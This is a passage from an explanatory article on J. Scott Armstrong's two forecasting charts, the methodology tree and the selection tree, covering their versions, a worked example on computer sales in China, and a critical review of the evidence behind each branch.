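# J. Scott Armstrong's trees for classifying and selecting forecasting methods

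## What are Armstrong's two trees, and which methods do they cover?

J. Scott Armstrong (1937–2023) was a professor of marketing at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania who spent most of his career studying which forecasting methods work, and when. He drew two charts of these methods, which people often confuse because both are called trees. The methodology tree classifies methods by the kind of knowledge they use and shows how they are related. The selection tree is a flow chart in which a forecaster answers questions about the problem, beginning with whether there are enough objective data, and arrives at a recommended method.

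The difference matters because including a method on the methodology tree does not mean Armstrong recommended it. The 1999 version has eleven methods. One of them uses statistical models to search the data for relationships without any theory, and Armstrong thought the evidence for it was weak. The selection tree, which Armstrong (2001) published in *Selecting Forecasting Methods*, leads only to the other ten.

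### Where the charts came from

Armstrong founded the *Journal of Forecasting* in 1982 and wrote hundreds of papers, according to the Wharton School's *J. Scott Armstrong* (2023), a notice of his death. The trees are part of the forecasting principles project, which he led from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to collect experimental findings from every area of forecasting and restate them as advice. According to Green and Armstrong's *Demand Forecasting* (2012), 39 researchers took part and 123 experts reviewed the work. (Kesten Green, of the University of South Australia, was Armstrong's regular co-author.) The project produced 139 "principles", each pairing an action with the conditions under which it helps. One principle is to break a forecasting problem into parts, and its conditions include high uncertainty and very large or very small numbers.

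Armstrong (2001), in *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, grouped the principles into 16 categories and graded the evidence for each principle. He posted a draft online for comment, and the site had over 36,000 visitors during the three-year review. He acknowledged that many principles rest on expert opinion. He marked these "received wisdom" where the vast majority of experts agreed, or "common sense" where he found it hard to imagine otherwise.

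The principles appeared in *Principles of Forecasting* (2001), a handbook that Armstrong edited. According to *Ice Hockey, Homicide and the Principles of Forecasting*, Knowledge at Wharton's review of the book, its sections run from role playing, intentions, expert opinions and conjoint analysis through to econometric methods. These sections more or less follow the methodology tree. The chapter with the selection tree comes straight after them.

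### The methodology tree, from the top

Two book chapters from 1999 carry the eleven-method version: Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, and Armstrong and Brodie (1999), in *Forecasting for Marketing*. In outline it looks like this:

- Judgmental knowledge
  - About one's own behaviour
    - In a role: role playing
    - Not in a role: intentions, and below them conjoint analysis
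  - About other people's behaviour: expert opinions, and below them judgmental bootstrapping
- Statistical knowledge
  - One variable: extrapolation, and below it rule-based forecasting
  - Several variables
    - Theory-based: econometric models
    - Data-based: multivariate models
- Drawing on both sides: analogies and expert systems

Armstrong first divides forecasting methods by their source of knowledge, which is either judgmental or statistical. The last step in a judgmental method is mental, even if the experts have data and follow a strict procedure, whereas the last step in a statistical method is a calculation.

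He then divides judgment into intentions surveys, in which respondents predict their own behaviour, and expert opinion, in which experts predict what others will do. Armstrong's example is the Minicar Mass Transit System, a proposed transport scheme for cities. He and a colleague asked potential customers whether they intended to subscribe. They could have made the same forecast by asking half a dozen transport experts what percentage of the target market would subscribe. A survey needs many customers because they have to represent the market. Experts don't have to be representative, and Armstrong and Brodie recommend using between 5 and 20 of them, weighted equally.

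Predictions of one's own behaviour divide again, according to whether people answer as themselves or in a role. In role playing, participants act out a situation as the people involved, and the decision they reach is the forecast. The appliance maker Philco once wanted supermarkets to sell its products through a discount plan. To forecast whether the supermarket managers would accept, researchers had groups of people act out the meeting. If the managers were simply asked what they would do, each would have to guess their own opening move, the other side's reply, their own reply to that, and so on. Armstrong thought this was too complicated for most people to work through in their heads. In later papers, he and Green call role playing "simulated interaction" when the parties interact, and note that students can play the parts in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes.

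Below intentions and expert opinions come two methods that turn people's answers into an equation. In conjoint analysis, customers choose among perhaps twenty versions of a product, say tablet computers that differ in price, weight and battery life. The analyst then runs a regression, a calculation that finds the weights on those features that best reproduce the choices. In judgmental bootstrapping, the analyst does the same thing to experts. Suppose a retail chain's experts forecast first-year sales for a set of proposed shops. A regression might summarise their forecasts as

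forecast sales = a + b₁ × (closeness of competitors) + b₂ × (local population) + b₃ × (passing traffic)

where a and the b's are numbers estimated from the experts' answers. For the next shop, the chain uses the equation and leaves the experts alone. The case for doing so is that the equation applies the experts' own weights in the same way every time, and experts do not. (The name has nothing to do with the "bootstrap" of statistics textbooks, which means resampling data.) Armstrong had ambitions for the method. On a flight from Denver he found himself next to the owner of the Philadelphia Flyers and resolved to sell him bootstrapping models for choosing hockey players, a story that Knowledge at Wharton retells from the handbook.

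Three of the eleven methods can use almost the same equation and differ mainly in the left-hand variable, which is customers' stated choices in conjoint analysis, experts' forecasts in judgmental bootstrapping, and actual sales in an econometric model. The econometric model belongs on the statistical side of the chart.

The statistical side divides by the number of variables. Extrapolation uses one: the past values of the series itself, such as annual car sales, with no attempt to explain them. The most popular version is exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight than old ones. In its simplest form the rule is

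new forecast = α × (latest actual value) + (1 − α) × (previous forecast)

with α somewhere between 0 and 1. If last month's forecast was 100, actual sales were 120 and α is 0.3, the new forecast is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106. Repeating the step every month makes the weight on any old observation shrink by a constant factor. Fuller versions add terms for trend and season.

Extrapolation ignores what managers know about why a series moves. Rule-based forecasting, one level down, is Armstrong's attempt to fix this. Its rules use domain knowledge (what people know about the particular situation) to choose among several extrapolations and weight them. Experts say which way they expect the underlying forces to push the series, such as towards growth, towards decay, or back towards a usual level. If sales have been rising but managers expect these forces to push them down, the rules stop the forecast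 from continuing the upward trend.

Methods that use several variables differ in where the relationships come from. An econometric model starts from theory. The analyst picks the causes, such as price and advertising, decides the expected direction of each effect beforehand, often has a rough idea of its size from earlier studies, and then uses data to refine the estimates. A data-based multivariate model does not use theory. An analyst might feed dozens of economic series into a program and keep whichever ones happened to move before sales did. This is the method missing from the selection tree. Armstrong objected in his environmental chapter that such models ignore people's existing expertise, cost a lot, and make mistakes hard to detect.

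Analogies are harder to classify because they require both judgment and data. An expert judges which past situations are similar, and the forecaster uses data on their outcomes to predict the new one. For example, to estimate how much a drug's sales will fall when its patent expires, a forecaster looks at what happened to similar drugs. Of the two 1999 chapters, the environmental one lists the method under judgment and the marketing one lists it under statistical sources.

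Expert systems draw on the widest mix of sources. They are collections of explicit rules for making a forecast. Developers often get these rules by having an expert talk aloud while forecasting. A sales planner might explain that she always lowers her forecast for the month after a big promotion, and that remark becomes a rule. Developers can also take rules from bootstrapping models, conjoint studies or published econometric work.

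### Why judgment and statistics meet lower down

A label along the side of the chart indicates that methods nearer the bottom integrate judgment and statistics more. Among these lower methods, conjoint analysis and bootstrapping apply regression to people's opinions, while rule-based forecasting uses experts' knowledge to correct a calculation. An expert system may combine elements of all of these.

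Armstrong cared about this partly because each kind of knowledge can partly make up for a weakness in the other. People know about things that are not in the data yet, but they are inconsistent and biased. Calculations are consistent, but an extrapolation will continue a trend that everyone in the business knows is over. Armstrong and Brodie argued that integrating the two can improve accuracy, and pointed to a decade of research on how to do it.

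The methodology tree is not strictly a tree, because its branches rejoin. Dotted lines mark connections that are possible but not necessary. "Judgmental" and "statistical" describe the two ends of a range, so it would be a mistake to use the chart to decide whether an expert system, for example, is one or the other. Armstrong and Brodie described expert systems among the statistical methods in 1999, but Armstrong and Green counted them as judgmental in 2012.

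### What the later versions added

The 2005 version of the chart, which accompanies Armstrong and Green (2005) in *Demand forecasting*, adds Delphi, prediction markets, structured analogies, neural nets and segmentation. Delphi was already in the 1999 chapters, though, as a good way to collect expert opinions.

In Delphi, a panel of experts make forecasts separately and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, the experts revise, and after two or three rounds the median becomes the forecast. A chain deciding where to put a shop could use Delphi to pool what property, traffic and retail specialists know without having them meet. In a prediction market, participants pool what they know by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and the price serves as the group's forecast.

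Structured analogies are a stricter form of the analogies on the 1999 chart. Experts list similar cases, rate how similar each one is, and match each outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. The administrator then takes the outcome of the case each expert rated most similar. The procedure is meant to stop people from choosing one convenient precedent to support a forecast they have already made.

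Segmentation means dividing a mixed group into parts that respond differently and forecasting each part. An airline, for example, might forecast business and leisure travellers separately because a fare rise affects them differently. Neural nets are programs that adjust a large number of internal weights until their output fits past data. They are another method that the chart includes but Armstrong advised against. Armstrong and Brodie told readers in 1999 to ignore them, and Green and Armstrong still listed them among methods to avoid in 2012.

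By then the list had reached 17 categories, twelve judgmental and five quantitative. The definitions in that paper and in Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, an encyclopedia entry that presents the two trees as separate figures, fill in the rest of the vocabulary:

- Unaided judgment is an expert's forecast without any structured procedure, such as a sales director's guess at next year's orders. It is the most common method of all.
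- The nominal group technique has people forecast alone, discuss, then forecast alone again. A committee might use it to estimate a building's completion date.
- Expectations differ from intentions in allowing for accidents. You may not intend to see a dentist in the next six months, but you know that you might have to.
- Decomposition splits a quantity into parts. A brand's sales, for example, are the size of the market multiplied by the brand's share.
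- Game theory, as a forecasting method, means working out the parties' incentives and deducing what they will do, as with two rivals in a price war.
- Experimentation means trying something on a small scale, such as cutting a price in one town to see whether competitors follow.
- Quantitative analogies apply numbers from similar cases. Attendance at cinemas in comparable suburbs can stand in for demand in a new one.
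- The index method adds up scores for many causal factors. A shop site might get a point each for parking, traffic and the absence of rivals.

The 1999 chart's label "econometric models" later became "causal models". The new label is slightly wider because it also covers indexes, which use causes without estimating a regression weight for each one.

Combining forecasts means averaging the results of different methods or people by a rule fixed in advance. It is done after the individual forecasts are made, so it is not one of the eleven methods, and the selection tree puts it last.

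### The website and its dictionary

Armstrong published the trees online at forecastingprinciples.com, also known as ForPrin. In an archived copy of the home page, Principles of Forecasting, from March 2013, the top menu lists the two trees side by side under separate names. It also lists the principles, a checklist of them, a dictionary, and the Forecasting Canon, which condenses the 139 principles into nine overarching ones. The page also has a "forecasting audit", a procedure for judging an organisation's forecasting process against the principles. Further down are data, software, courses, a test of one's "forecasting IQ", and special interest groups on subjects from crime to tourism.

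According to its stated aim, the site "summarizes all useful knowledge about forecasting" for researchers, practitioners and educators. Armstrong and Green directed it. Wharton's marketing department sponsored it for the first nine years, and the International Institute of Forecasters, which Armstrong helped to found, had done so since July 2006.

The Forecasting Dictionary was also printed at the back of the handbook. Knowledge at Wharton thought it would help readers who were unsure of the terminology, and in 2003 a column in the trade magazine Plant Services, *Zero-cost, non-commercial, registration-free resources for learning about forecasting*, sent readers to the online version for the basics. Definitions also matter for research. Armstrong complained in *Selecting Forecasting Methods* that surveys of which methods companies use are hard to interpret because nobody has defined the methods.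 A manager who reports using "simple regression" might mean fitting a line to sales over time, which is extrapolation, or relating sales to price, which is a causal method. These belong on different branches of both trees. Without agreed definitions, comparisons of methods may be misleading.

It is doubtful that anyone still maintains the site. The latest news item in the archived copy dates from February 5, 2013. According to a notice from two months earlier, someone had attacked the site, the directors had cleaned the code, and a more secure version was on the way. *The homepage of Kesten Green* still linked to ForPrin in August 2026, but a link is weak evidence of upkeep, and Armstrong died in 2023. Because the charts changed between versions, it is better to cite "Armstrong's tree" by name and year than to point to the website.

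## How does the selection tree lead from a problem to a method?

The selection tree that Armstrong published in 2001 has twelve questions about the problem, but a forecaster has to answer only three to five of them to reach a method. In outline, with the paths as he describes them in the chapter, it looks like this:

- Are there sufficient objective data?
  - No (judgmental methods). Does the forecaster expect large changes?
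    - No. Is expertise expensive, or are the forecasts repetitive?
      - No: expert forecasting
      - Yes: judgmental bootstrapping
    - Yes. Is there conflict among a few decision makers?
      - No. Does the forecaster need policy analysis?
        - No: intentions
        - Yes. Who is the best source?
          - Experts: judgmental bootstrapping
          - Participants: conjoint analysis
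      - Yes. Do similar cases exist?
        - No: role playing
        - Yes: analogies
  - Yes (quantitative methods). Is there good knowledge of relationships?
    - No. What type of data is there?
      - Cross-section. Does the forecaster need policy analysis?
        - No: analogies
        - Yes: expert systems
      - Time series. Is there good domain knowledge?
        - No: extrapolation
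        - Yes: rule-based forecasting
    - Yes. Does the forecaster expect large changes?
      - No: extrapolation
      - Yes: econometric method

Judgmental bootstrapping, analogies and extrapolation each appear twice on the chart because two sets of answers lead to each method. In the text, Armstrong often mentions a second method where the chart gives only one, and he recommends experiments, which are not on the chart.

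### Are there enough data?

Objective data are records of what happened, such as past sales, as opposed to opinions about what will happen. Armstrong starts with them because he expects quantitative methods to be more accurate than judgment when there are enough data, and at worst about as accurate, provided that the forecaster is reasonably competent with the methods and the methods are fairly simple. He considers a method simple if you can explain it to a manager so clearly that the manager could explain it to someone else.

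Even after a "yes" answer, people use judgment to choose the quantitative procedure and often to supply some of its inputs.

### Choosing a judgmental method

If there are too few data, the forecaster next considers how much the situation will change. Armstrong defines a large change as a substantial departure from a simple projection of the past. When changes are small, he expects the methods to differ little in accuracy, so the choice depends mostly on cost. An expert can quickly produce a forecast tailored to the situation. This works well for a single forecast, but using experts gets expensive for a company that needs a forecast for every item in its sales catalogue. For such a company, Armstrong recommends judgmental bootstrapping, since the equation it produces is cheap to reuse and should also be more accurate than the experts.

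When changes are large, the forecaster has to consider who will determine the outcome, which is sometimes a few parties with opposing interests. Armstrong's example is the start of FedEx in the 1970s, when the US Post Office charged $1.50 for a special delivery letter and FedEx planned to charge $12.50 for a faster and more reliable service. FedEx could have forecast its competitors' responses by having people play executives of FedEx, the Post Office, and perhaps UPS, and trying out various plans on them.

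If similar cases exist, the forecaster can use their outcomes instead, although Armstrong warns that relevant ones are hard to find when changes are large. He suggests using the prohibition of alcohol to predict what would happen if drugs became legal, and earlier cases of generic competition to predict the sales of a branded drug. These examples are odd because neither is a conflict among a few decision makers, yet on the judgmental side of the chart only the conflict branch leads to analogies. A forecaster with several good precedents should probably use them even when there is no conflict.

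If there is no conflict, the choice depends on whether the forecaster needs policy analysis, a comparison of the results of different actions, such as charging different prices. Bootstrapping and conjoint analysis both suit this because each produces a model that can forecast the results of plans nobody was asked about. Armstrong chooses between them by whether experts or potential customers know more. Potential customers can probably predict their own behaviour better than anyone else if they get a realistic description of the product. But they cannot predict how more advertising would affect a company's sales, and an expert might be able to. Conjoint analysis also needs large samples, which cost money. For important forecasts, Armstrong suggests using both methods, since the difference between their results indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

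If there is only one plan, Armstrong recommends an intentions survey. For example, a city could ask residents how they would respond to a charge for each bag of rubbish. In the text, he also allows asking a few experts instead, as with the Minicar scheme, although in the chart expert forecasting is only for small changes.

### Choosing a quantitative method

On the other side of the chart, the forecaster first considers knowledge of relationships, meaning what people already know about how causes affect the outcome. For example, Armstrong and Brodie cite a review of 367 estimates in which a 1% rise in a brand's price went with an average fall of about 2.5% in its sales. A company that knows this does not have to estimate the effect of price from its own records alone.

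This knowledge is most useful when large changes are coming. If a company is about to cut its price by a third, an econometric model can estimate the effect, whereas an extrapolation of past sales takes no account of price. When changes are small, Armstrong thinks errors in measuring and forecasting the causes are likely to cancel out the benefit. Extrapolation is then often as accurate and needs less information. He also expects experts to do well when changes are small, though the chart leads to expert forecasting only when data are insufficient.

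Armstrong and Brodie print the same chart but do not always follow it. In one example, they recommend an econometric model to forecast the New Zealand market for white wine over five years, because there are ample data and good studies of how price and income affect demand. They do not consider whether the market will change much, although the chart leads to extrapolation if it will not.

When knowledge of relationships is poor, the choice of method depends on the type of data. Cross-sectional data cover many cases at one time, such as last year's sales at 200 shops. Time series cover one case over time, such as one shop's sales in each of the last 200 weeks.

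When the data are cross-sectional and there are no policies to compare, Armstrong recommends analogies. To predict whether a campaign to fluoridate the water in a New Zealand community will succeed, a forecaster could look at the many similar campaigns in the United States. He wants the sample to be large and chosen without bias. When the US Environmental Protection Agency considered a proposed oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it based its estimate of the risk of tanker spills on one port it considered comparable, Milford Haven in Britain. Armstrong says analysts should have rated all ports for similarity without knowing their spill rates, and only then looked at the rates for some of the most similar ones. If there are no suitable analogies, he suggests creating some with field or laboratory experiments, such as selling a product in a test market.

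If the forecaster does need to compare policies, the chart leads to expert systems. Armstrong considers them especially useful when the situation is complex and some experts forecast better than others, because the system can copy the best experts. In the accompanying text, he also suggests judgmental bootstrapping, which is cheaper but requires a lot of simplification.

Armstrong and Brodie explain this fork differently. They recommend analogies if domain knowledge is lacking and expert systems if it is available, and do not mention policy analysis. For example, a property manager who knows the shops well but wants only a single forecast would use analogies according to Armstrong, but an expert system according to Armstrong and Brodie. Armstrong's account is safer to follow because he wrote it as a commentary on the chart.

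Domain knowledge, such as knowing that a rival's factory will close in March, does matter for time series. It is easy to confuse with knowledge of relationships, such as knowing that lower prices raise sales. Rule-based forecasting can use domain knowledge but costs more than plain extrapolation. Extrapolation is sensible if nobody has such knowledge, the series is stable and the company needs many forecasts, as in inventory control. Armstrong suspected that people have useful domain knowledge in most situations, so the extrapolation branch may not apply often. He also thought that rule-based forecasting might work without domain knowledge, since its rules come from earlier research, but he acknowledged that there was little research on this.

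### One method or several?

After reaching a method, the forecaster considers whether other methods would also provide useful forecasts. If not, the selected method is enough. If so, Armstrong advises using them too and combining the results.

With this step, a forecaster does not need to be sure of the answer to every earlier question. Armstrong and Brodie recommend using different approaches when the conditions are unclear. Someone who cannot tell whether a market is about to change a lot could forecast with both an econometric model and extrapolation, then average the two forecasts.

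### Worked example: selling computers in China

Armstrong imagines someone who has to forecast personal computer sales in China over the next ten years and wants to use whatever has worked in similar situations. That person would be unlikely to find studies comparing forecasts of computer sales anywhere, let alone in China. The tree's questions partly make up for this lack of studies because they are about general conditions, such as the amount of data, that very different problems can share.

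Armstrong's next example is a company that plans to sell a new computer in China and has to decide on its price, advertising and design. He discusses this case under large changes without conflict. The company wants to compare policies, so he chooses judgmental bootstrapping. Experts would forecast sales for about 20 marketing plans that vary systematically, and a model based on their forecasts would predict sales for the other plans.

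Armstrong does not take the company any further through the chart. The following variations are illustrations, and each starts again from his case and changes one of its answers:

- **The best source is participants.** The company's experts know computers but have never sold anything in China, so they can only guess what buyers there want. The company should show potential buyers a set of designs at different prices and use conjoint analysis. It will still need someone else to estimate the effect of advertising.
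- **There is no need for policy analysis.** Head office has already settled the price, design and advertising, and only wants to know how many computers to ship. An intentions survey about that one offer is enough.
- **There is conflict among a few decision makers.** Sales depend mostly on whether the largest Chinese manufacturer starts a price war. The company should have people play the two management teams and see what they decide. If the same manufacturer has faced several foreign entrants before, the company can use those cases as analogies.
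- **There are sufficient objective data.** The company is now replacing an older model, and has ten years of sales figures, prices and household incomes for every province. This answer moves it to the quantitative side, where it has to consider its knowledge of relationships. If it knows roughly how price and income affect sales, and still expects large changes, it should use an econometric model.

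The first two variations have the same product and market as Armstrong's version, but the method changes because the company has different experts or a different decision to make. So the question "How should we forecast computer sales in China?" doesn't give enough information to choose a method using the tree.

### The January 2006 version

The selection tree grew as Armstrong added methods to it. In *The Forecasting Canon*, Armstrong (2005) gave nine generalisations about how to improve accuracy. The first is to match the method to the situation, and he included a version of the tree with 17 types of method to help with this. His website also had a hypertext version, where readers could click through to research, software and consultants.

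The January 2006 version adds a question on the judgmental side about accuracy feedback, meaning whether forecasters find out how accurate they were. According to Green and colleagues, who describe the later tree, unaided judgment is quick and cheap, and may be adequate when changes are small. It is most likely to be useful when forecasters know the situation well and get good feedback, as in weather forecasting or betting on sports. A manager who launches one product every five years gets far less practice than a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether it rained, so a procedure such as Delphi is a better choice for the manager.

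The 2001 chart did not list unaided judgment, Delphi, prediction markets, decomposition, quantitative analogies or segmentation. The old econometric endpoint has become a choice among several causal methods. According to Green and colleagues, this choice depends on the number of variables, whether they move together, and the number of observations. They think a regression on non-experimental data can typically handle no more than three or four variables, however large the sample. If a chain of shops believes that fifteen factors matter, it should take their weights from earlier studies and expert knowledge, as in the index method, rather than estimate them from its own sales records.

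Armstrong's list of methods grew, but he did not become more confident in all of them. Expert systems had been an endpoint of the tree since 2001, yet by 2012 Green and Armstrong considered it premature to recommend them for demand forecasting.

The later tree also has a final check, after the combining step, for important information that the methods left out. A recent event might not be in the data yet, experts might know about a coming change, or the model might lack a key variable. Green and colleagues advise against adjusting the forecast unless something like this applies. When it does, they want several experts to follow written instructions and record their adjustments and reasons before seeing the forecast. For example, a sales director who thinks a dock strike will reduce sales by 5% should write down that figure first. Otherwise, the director would be tempted to pick whatever adjustment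 brings the forecast to the number he or she wanted.

### What the forecaster still has to judge

The 2001 chapter does not define "sufficient" data. Armstrong acknowledged that it is not always clear how much is enough and that research offered little guidance. The data must also be relevant and reliable, and they must vary. For example, a forecaster cannot estimate the effect of a price change from ten years of monthly sales at a constant price. The chapter comes closest to giving a threshold when it cites a laboratory study by Bailey and Gupta of how long groups took to assemble a construction toy. Judgment was more accurate than equations after two or four trials and less accurate after eight, but this result is little help in forecasting something like computer sales.

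"Large" change is just as vague. For cross-sectional data, Armstrong uses the term for large differences among the cases, such as how well the players a sports team might choose perform. For time series, he measured change in more than one way in his own studies. With air travel, he assumed that change would be greater for forecasts further ahead. With camera sales, he grouped countries by how much their sales had actually changed, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. He admitted that this grouping was a limitation. Deciding whether to expect a large change requires a rough forecast before the tree has recommended a way of making one.

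Armstrong and Brodie's wine examples add to the confusion. In one, a company is considering whether to plant a premium grape that is new to its market, and they recommend a formal judgmental method partly because the planting requires a large investment. But a large investment doesn't necessarily mean a large change, since a company can spend a lot to enter a market that changes little from year to year.

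The tree has no thresholds for "good" knowledge, "expensive" expertise or a "few" decision makers either. Two competent people could therefore start with the same problem and end up with different methods. In the China case, a manager who thinks the new computer will sell much like the company's last one might just ask an expert for a forecast, while a colleague who expects it to open a new market would commission a bootstrapping model.

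## How strong is the evidence behind each branch?

Some branches of the selection tree have much stronger evidence than others. Dozens of studies by many researchers support using causal models when large changes are coming. The evidence for role playing comes from eight conflicts that Kesten Green studied, and most of the evidence for rule-based forecasting comes from the people who developed it. Nearly all of this research also predates modern machine learning, which has since done well against the simple methods Armstrong preferred.

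### Data or judgment

The research behind the tree's first question began with predictions about people. According to Armstrong, T. R. Sarbin predicted the academic success of 162 college freshmen in 1943 and found statistical methods more accurate than judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl extended the finding to other situations, and by 1996 Grove and Meehl considered it hard to find studies in which judges beat quantitative models. This evidence is strong and did not come from Armstrong, but it is about cross-sectional predictions, such as which students will do well.

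The results for time series are more mixed. Armstrong collected 27 studies with few data and small expected changes. Judgment was more accurate in 17, less accurate in seven, and tied in three. That fits the tree, which leads to judgmental methods when there are few data.

The construction-toy study is less favourable to equations than Armstrong's summary suggests. He reports that equations did better than judgment once there were eight trials to work from, but Bailey and Gupta (1999) conclude in *Judgement in learning-curve forecasting* that judgment was better overall. Of their 79 subjects, 52 beat the fitted curve across the set of 120 forecasts, although none had field experience with such curves. Judgment also did better when forecasting further ahead, where Armstrong would usually expect quantitative methods to have more of an advantage.

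Economic forecasts show the pattern Armstrong expected. Braun and Yaniv found that economists were more accurate than quantitative models at estimating the current level, about as accurate one quarter ahead and less accurate four quarters ahead. Green and Armstrong also cite Philip Tetlock's 20-year study, in which 284 experts made more than 82,000 forecasts on subjects such as economic growth and health spending. The experts were little more accurate than non-experts and less accurate than simple models.

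Bretschneider and colleagues surveyed US state governments about their tax and revenue forecasts for 1975–85, and 28 states replied. Those that used quantitative methods had smaller errors. The states chose their own methods, though, so the ones with better finance departments may have been more likely to choose quantitative ones.

### Causal models or extrapolation

Geoffrey Allen and Robert Fildes, who wrote the econometrics chapter of Armstrong's handbook, compiled the largest set of comparisons. By Armstrong's count from their tables, causal methods were more accurate than extrapolation in 34 studies of short-term forecasts and less accurate in 21, a success rate of about 62%. For longer forecasts, the count was 58 to 20, or about 74%. These counts don't reflect the size of the errors, and a longer horizon serves as a proxy for larger change.

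Armstrong's earlier tally supports this. When changes were small, causal methods won nine comparisons, lost six and tied six, but they won all seven comparisons of long-term forecasts.

The evidence for the other branch, using extrapolation when changes are small, is weaker. Causal methods still did better slightly more often in both tallies, but Armstrong argues that the gain is too small and unreliable to justify the extra work. In *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, he surveyed 21 experts in econometrics, and 95% agreed that econometric methods give more accurate short-term forecasts. He then reviewed 41 studies and found little support for this. That is a good reason not to build an econometric model for a stable market, but a company that already has one probably shouldn't discard it.

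Armstrong also tested the effect of change directly, using camera sales in 17 countries. He fitted a model to data from 1960 to 1965 and "forecast" backwards to 1954. The model's errors were 81% as large as those of a combination of extrapolations where sales had changed moderately, 73% as large where changes were large, and 32% as large where they were very large.

### The air travel study

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (Armstrong and Grohman, 1972) compared three sets of forecasts of US domestic air travel for 1963–68.

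The first set was the official forecasts of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose staff looked at past trends and adjusted them for expected changes in income, population and fares. The second extrapolated the average growth rate of the previous ten years.

The third set came from an econometric model. Armstrong and Grohman estimated in advance how fares, income, speed and safety affect the number of miles each person flies, then refined those estimates with data up to 1962. They forecast later fares and income crudely, by continuing the growth rates of the previous ten years, rather than using the actual values.

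Each method forecast the six years after 1962. Armstrong and Grohman then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast the remaining five years, continuing this way until they had 21 forecasts from each method. The average error was 5.8% for the econometric model, 19.3% for the extrapolation and 28.1% for the FAA.

Armstrong's 2001 chapter gives the errors by horizon, but only for the FAA and the model:

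| Years ahead | Number of forecasts | FAA error | Econometric model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 25.1% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 34.1% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 42.1% | 6.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 45.0% | 0.7% |

The last row shows a striking difference, but it rests on one forecast. It also strongly affects the overall averages of 28.1% for the FAA and 5.8% for the model, because they weight all six rows equally. If every forecast counts equally instead, the average error is about 21.5% for the FAA and about 6.2% for the model, so the model is still much more accurate.

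A bigger problem is that the events had already happened when Armstrong and Grohman made their forecasts. They thought this would not matter much because they were not experts on air travel. But they had used some trial and error to choose the model, and it would have been hard not to know that flying had boomed. The 21 forecasts also cover the same six years of one market, so they are much less informative than 21 separate tests.

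The competing forecasts were not very strong either. The FAA's forecasts were always too low and were worse than a simple extrapolation, which Armstrong and Grohman found strange. They suggested that a regulator may have trouble staying unbiased. They tried one other extrapolation, which did much worse, but did not try exponential smoothing.

The best reply to these objections is that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had independently built a model with similar variables and estimated effects. Forecasts from 1959 with an earlier version of that model also beat an extrapolation for 1960–65, and did relatively better at longer horizons. So the result probably wasn't just due to a lucky choice of model, but it still comes from a single market in which fares were falling quickly and incomes were rising.

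### Conflict: role playing or analogies

Green tested methods of forecasting decisions in conflicts, using eight real cases that included union-management disputes, a hostile takeover attempt and a negotiation over a supply channel. Green and colleagues report that simulated interaction predicted the decision correctly 62% of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 31% of the time, as were experts in game theory. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

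Simulated interaction doubled the success rate from 31% to 62%, which is a large gain, and the comparison with chance makes the experts look poor. But there were only eight conflicts, and having more people forecast the same conflict does not make up for that. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Green and Armstrong say that simulated interaction reduced errors by 57%, but these rates give a reduction of 45%, so they must have calculated it differently.

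Green and Armstrong tested "role thinking", in which people imagine themselves in the other side's position, and found that it did not improve forecasts. This supports Armstrong's view that people have to act out the interaction to get the benefit.

Structured analogies were right 60% of the time, against 32% for unaided judgment, but only when the experts could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Role playing did about as well without such favourable conditions, so these results do not justify the tree's preference for analogies when similar cases exist. For an important conflict, it makes sense to try both.

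The evidence for this fork comes more from Armstrong and his collaborators than it does for most others. Green ran the simulated interaction tests and worked with Armstrong on the analogies, and they often summarise the results together. Researchers outside this group have found support for analogies in other kinds of problems. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer used a similar procedure to forecast the box office revenue of 19 unreleased films, and their errors were less than half those of regression models.

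Armstrong also retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum in Israel. Team members expected a proposal to take 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years. The team took eight years. The story supports using good precedents outside the tree's conflict branch as well, since the project did not involve a conflict.

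### Domain knowledge: rule-based forecasting or extrapolation

In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001) review the tests of the method they had helped to develop. The main test used 90 annual series from the first M-competition, one of the contests led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis in which different methods forecast the same series.

For forecasts one year ahead, the median error was 3.0% for rule-based forecasting and 3.5% for an equally weighted average of extrapolations. For forecasts six years ahead, the errors were 11.9% and 20.7%. Green and Armstrong report these differences as error reductions of 13% and 42%. The 42% slightly overstates the advantage of rule-based forecasting, because the typical method in the competition did better than the average of extrapolations, with an error of 19.0% at six years. Compared with that method, the reduction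 is about 37%.

The results also suggest when domain knowledge matters. Rule-based forecasting beat the equally weighted average across the 104 series where the developers could say which way the underlying forces were pushing, but had no advantage across the 22 where they could not. In another analysis, knowing the forces helped when the two coders agreed that the forces were clear, and hurt slightly when they did not. A manager with only a vague feeling about a market should therefore be careful about answering "yes" to the question on domain knowledge.

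The M3 competition of 2000 was a harder test because it provided very little domain knowledge. Rule-based forecasting still beat the equally weighted average on annual series, but not on quarterly or monthly ones. This is a serious limitation for companies, which often need monthly forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they had developed and tested the method mainly on annual data.

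Much of the benefit of rule-based forecasting may come from one simple rule, which is not to extend a trend when there is good reason to expect the series to move the other way. In tests on Chinese epidemics, US Navy personnel, consumer product sales, and a mixture of economic and demographic series, extending a trend that conflicted with the expected forces produced long-term errors 56% to 120% larger than assuming no change. No commercial program for rule-based forecasting existed in 2001, but anyone can apply this rule with ordinary software.

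### Experts or participants

For this fork, Armstrong relied on a study by J. B. Lemert of two referendums in Oregon in 1982. Lemert asked 58 political experts and 283 voters to predict the results. On the first referendum, 73.2% of the experts and 63.3% of the voters were right, and on the second, 89.5% of the experts and 61.4% of the voters were. The voters seemed to be influenced by their hopes. Averaged over the two votes, 70% of those who voted "yes" expected the measure to pass, compared with 25% of those who voted "no".

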